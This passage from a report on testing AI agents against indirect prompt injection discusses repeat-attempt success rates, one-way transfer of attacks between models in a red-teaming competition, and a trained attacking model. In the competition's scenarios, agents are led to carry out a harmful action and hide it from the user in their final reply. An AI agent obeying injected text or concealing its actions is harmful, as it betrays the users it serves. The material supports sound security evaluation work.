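The testers then tried each attack 25 times, since a language model may respond differently each time. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when they counted an attack as successful if any attempt worked.

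This is a much smaller rise than the overall average would suggest. If every case had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 25 would be:

1 − (1 − 0.57)²⁵ = 1 − 0.43²⁵ ≈ 0.9999999993

If every attempt had the same 57% chance of success, fewer than one case in a billion would resist all 25 attempts. In the experiment about one in five did, so the cases must differ widely. For example, single-attempt success rates of 100%, 95%, 75%, 15% and 0% on the five tasks would average 57%. After 25 attempts, success would be practically certain on the first three tasks, 98% likely on the fourth and still impossible on the fifth, for an average of just under 80%.

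These rates are invented. Other combinations would give the same averages, but all of them must include cases that rarely or never succeed. A case with only an even chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts must have less than a 3% chance on each. Repeating an attack therefore helps greatly if it sometimes works, but if it almost never works, repetition hardly helps and the attacker needs a better text.

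Repetition also costs money. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated in 2024 that one run of all 629 cases on GPT-4o cost about $35, so 25 runs would have cost about $875. A tester with a limited budget could try every case once and then repeat only the failures.

### One-way transfer in the Gray Swan competition

CAISI reused its attacks in different environments, but only against one model. Better evidence on transfer between models comes from a competition that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, held in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and left no sign of it in its final reply. Code checked the action, and a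 language model graded the reply.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks succeeded at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting every attempt, including early drafts. Participants still succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. The number of successes kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

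But unlike most real attackers, the participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore consider the results an upper bound for attacks that involve a single turn by the agent. More capable models were not reliably harder or easier to attack, although in the 2024 AgentDojo tests they had tended to be easier.

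After the competition, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on other vulnerable models.

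Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit a general weakness in how models follow instructions to beat a robust model, while simpler tricks are enough to beat a weak one. The data fit this explanation, but with only 44 attacks, a rate of 44% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Participants could also adapt a text that had worked on one model to attack another, which may have made transfer look easier than it is.

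Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the model that the attacks had originally beaten. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A tester who wants to measure transfer should therefore also rerun each attack on its original target. If an attack works 60% of the time there and 50% of the time on a new model, its success rate has dropped by only 10 percentage points, even though it fails half the time on the new model.

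Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, writes that an attacker who beats the most robust model can probably beat every model. This is plausible for an attacker with a varied collection of texts, because only one has to work on each model, but it is too strong a claim for a single text, which might well fail on a given model.

The one-way pattern also limits what outsiders can learn from the published data. Gray Swan released the test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL, which it considered safe to publish because none had worked on any closed model. Testers should therefore expect a success rate near zero when they try these attacks on a closed model, and that result would not be evidence of robustness. Gray Swan keeps most of the stronger attacks private but offers to test models on the full set. It has also repeated the competition with new scenarios,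 most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### A trained attacker on new models and tasks

The competition and CAISI's study reused texts people had written. A trained attacker might adapt better to a new sandbox because it can write a new text for each case. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Climbing the Hill* with an attacking model they had trained on GPT-5.6-Terra. They used the same training method as PISmith, which Yin also led.

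They used AgentDyn, a sandbox with 560 test cases in three groups: work on the software site GitHub, everyday tasks and shopping. They ran the attacker, without further training, on six models that were new to it. The table shows its success rates in per cent, for a single attempt and for at least one success in ten attempts.

| Target | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4 | 95.4 |
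| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 49.0 | 87.1 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4 | 47.3 |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2 | 35.5 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6 | 21.8 |

SecOPD is a training method meant to make a model resist adaptive injections. A fixed attack text succeeded in 3.6% of cases on the Qwen model with this defence and never on the other five models. The attacking model without any training almost never succeeded on any of the six.

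The overall rates somewhat overstate the attacker's success on unfamiliar tasks, because it had trained on the GitHub tasks, which make up a third of the cases. On GPT-6-Luna, its success rate in ten attempts was 80% on GitHub tasks, 47% on everyday tasks and 15% on shopping. The average of the two unfamiliar groups is about 31%, well below the overall 47.3%. The pattern was different on the Qwen model, where the attacker did best on everyday tasks, at 97.5%.

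Yin and colleagues also tested their attackers in an unfamiliar sandbox, AgentDojo, this time keeping the target model the same. Both attackers' success rates within ten attempts were about 15 percentage points lower than on AgentDyn. The rate fell from 87.5% to 72.5% for the attacker trained on GPT-5.6-Luna, and from 45.0% to 29.9% for the one trained on GPT-5.6-Terra.

The loss varied widely by environment. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, the attacker succeeded in 91.4% of Slack cases, 36.4% of Travel cases, 26.4% of Banking cases and 17.7% of Workspace cases. Slack was also the easiest environment to attack in the 2024 tests, where the success rate against GPT-4o was 92%. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that this is because outsiders write much of what the agent reads there. If so, the environment partly explains the high rate, and a company whose agent reads mostly internal data could expect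 a lower one.

A reused attacker can also be trained further. After further training on Muse-Spark-1.2, the attacker's success rate on that model in ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. It then reached 73.9% on the newer Muse-Spark-1.3, which its developer, Meta, had reported to be more resistant to injections. A reused attacker's initial success rate may therefore be far below its rate after further training. Yin and colleagues ran all these tests in public sandboxes with invented data and accessed the models through their providers' ordinary interfaces.

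### When reuse fails

Reuse fails most predictably when the generator was developed against a much weaker target. The Qwen3 VL attacks had no effect on Claude Opus 4.5, and Yin and colleagues likewise found that success against a weak model did little to prepare an attacker for a strong one. A tester who has a choice should start with attacks that have beaten a robust model.

Details left over from the old sandbox can also weaken an attack. In the 2024 AgentDojo tests, an attack that addressed nobody by name succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases. Using the wrong name for the user or the model lowered the rate to about 23%, while using the correct names for both raised it only to 47.7%. A generator that still uses the previous user's name could therefore roughly halve the measured success rate and make the new agent look more robust than it is.

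A reused generator's attacks can fail because of how the new sandbox is set up. The email program may shorten long messages or strip out formatting before the assistant reads them, or the assistant may lack a tool that the goal requires. If none of the generator's attacks succeed, the tester should check the logs to see whether the full text reached the model, and confirm that the assistant can carry out the goal when asked directly. If both checks pass, the next step is to use the generator to develop attacks against the new assistant, as CAISI's testers did by hand.

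If the generator still never succeeds, the tester can calculate an upper limit on its success rate. With no successes in 100 independent cases, the 95% upper limit is about 3%, because a true rate of 3% would produce no successes only about 5% of the time. The limit applies to that generator, with that number of attempts, on tasks like the ones in the test.
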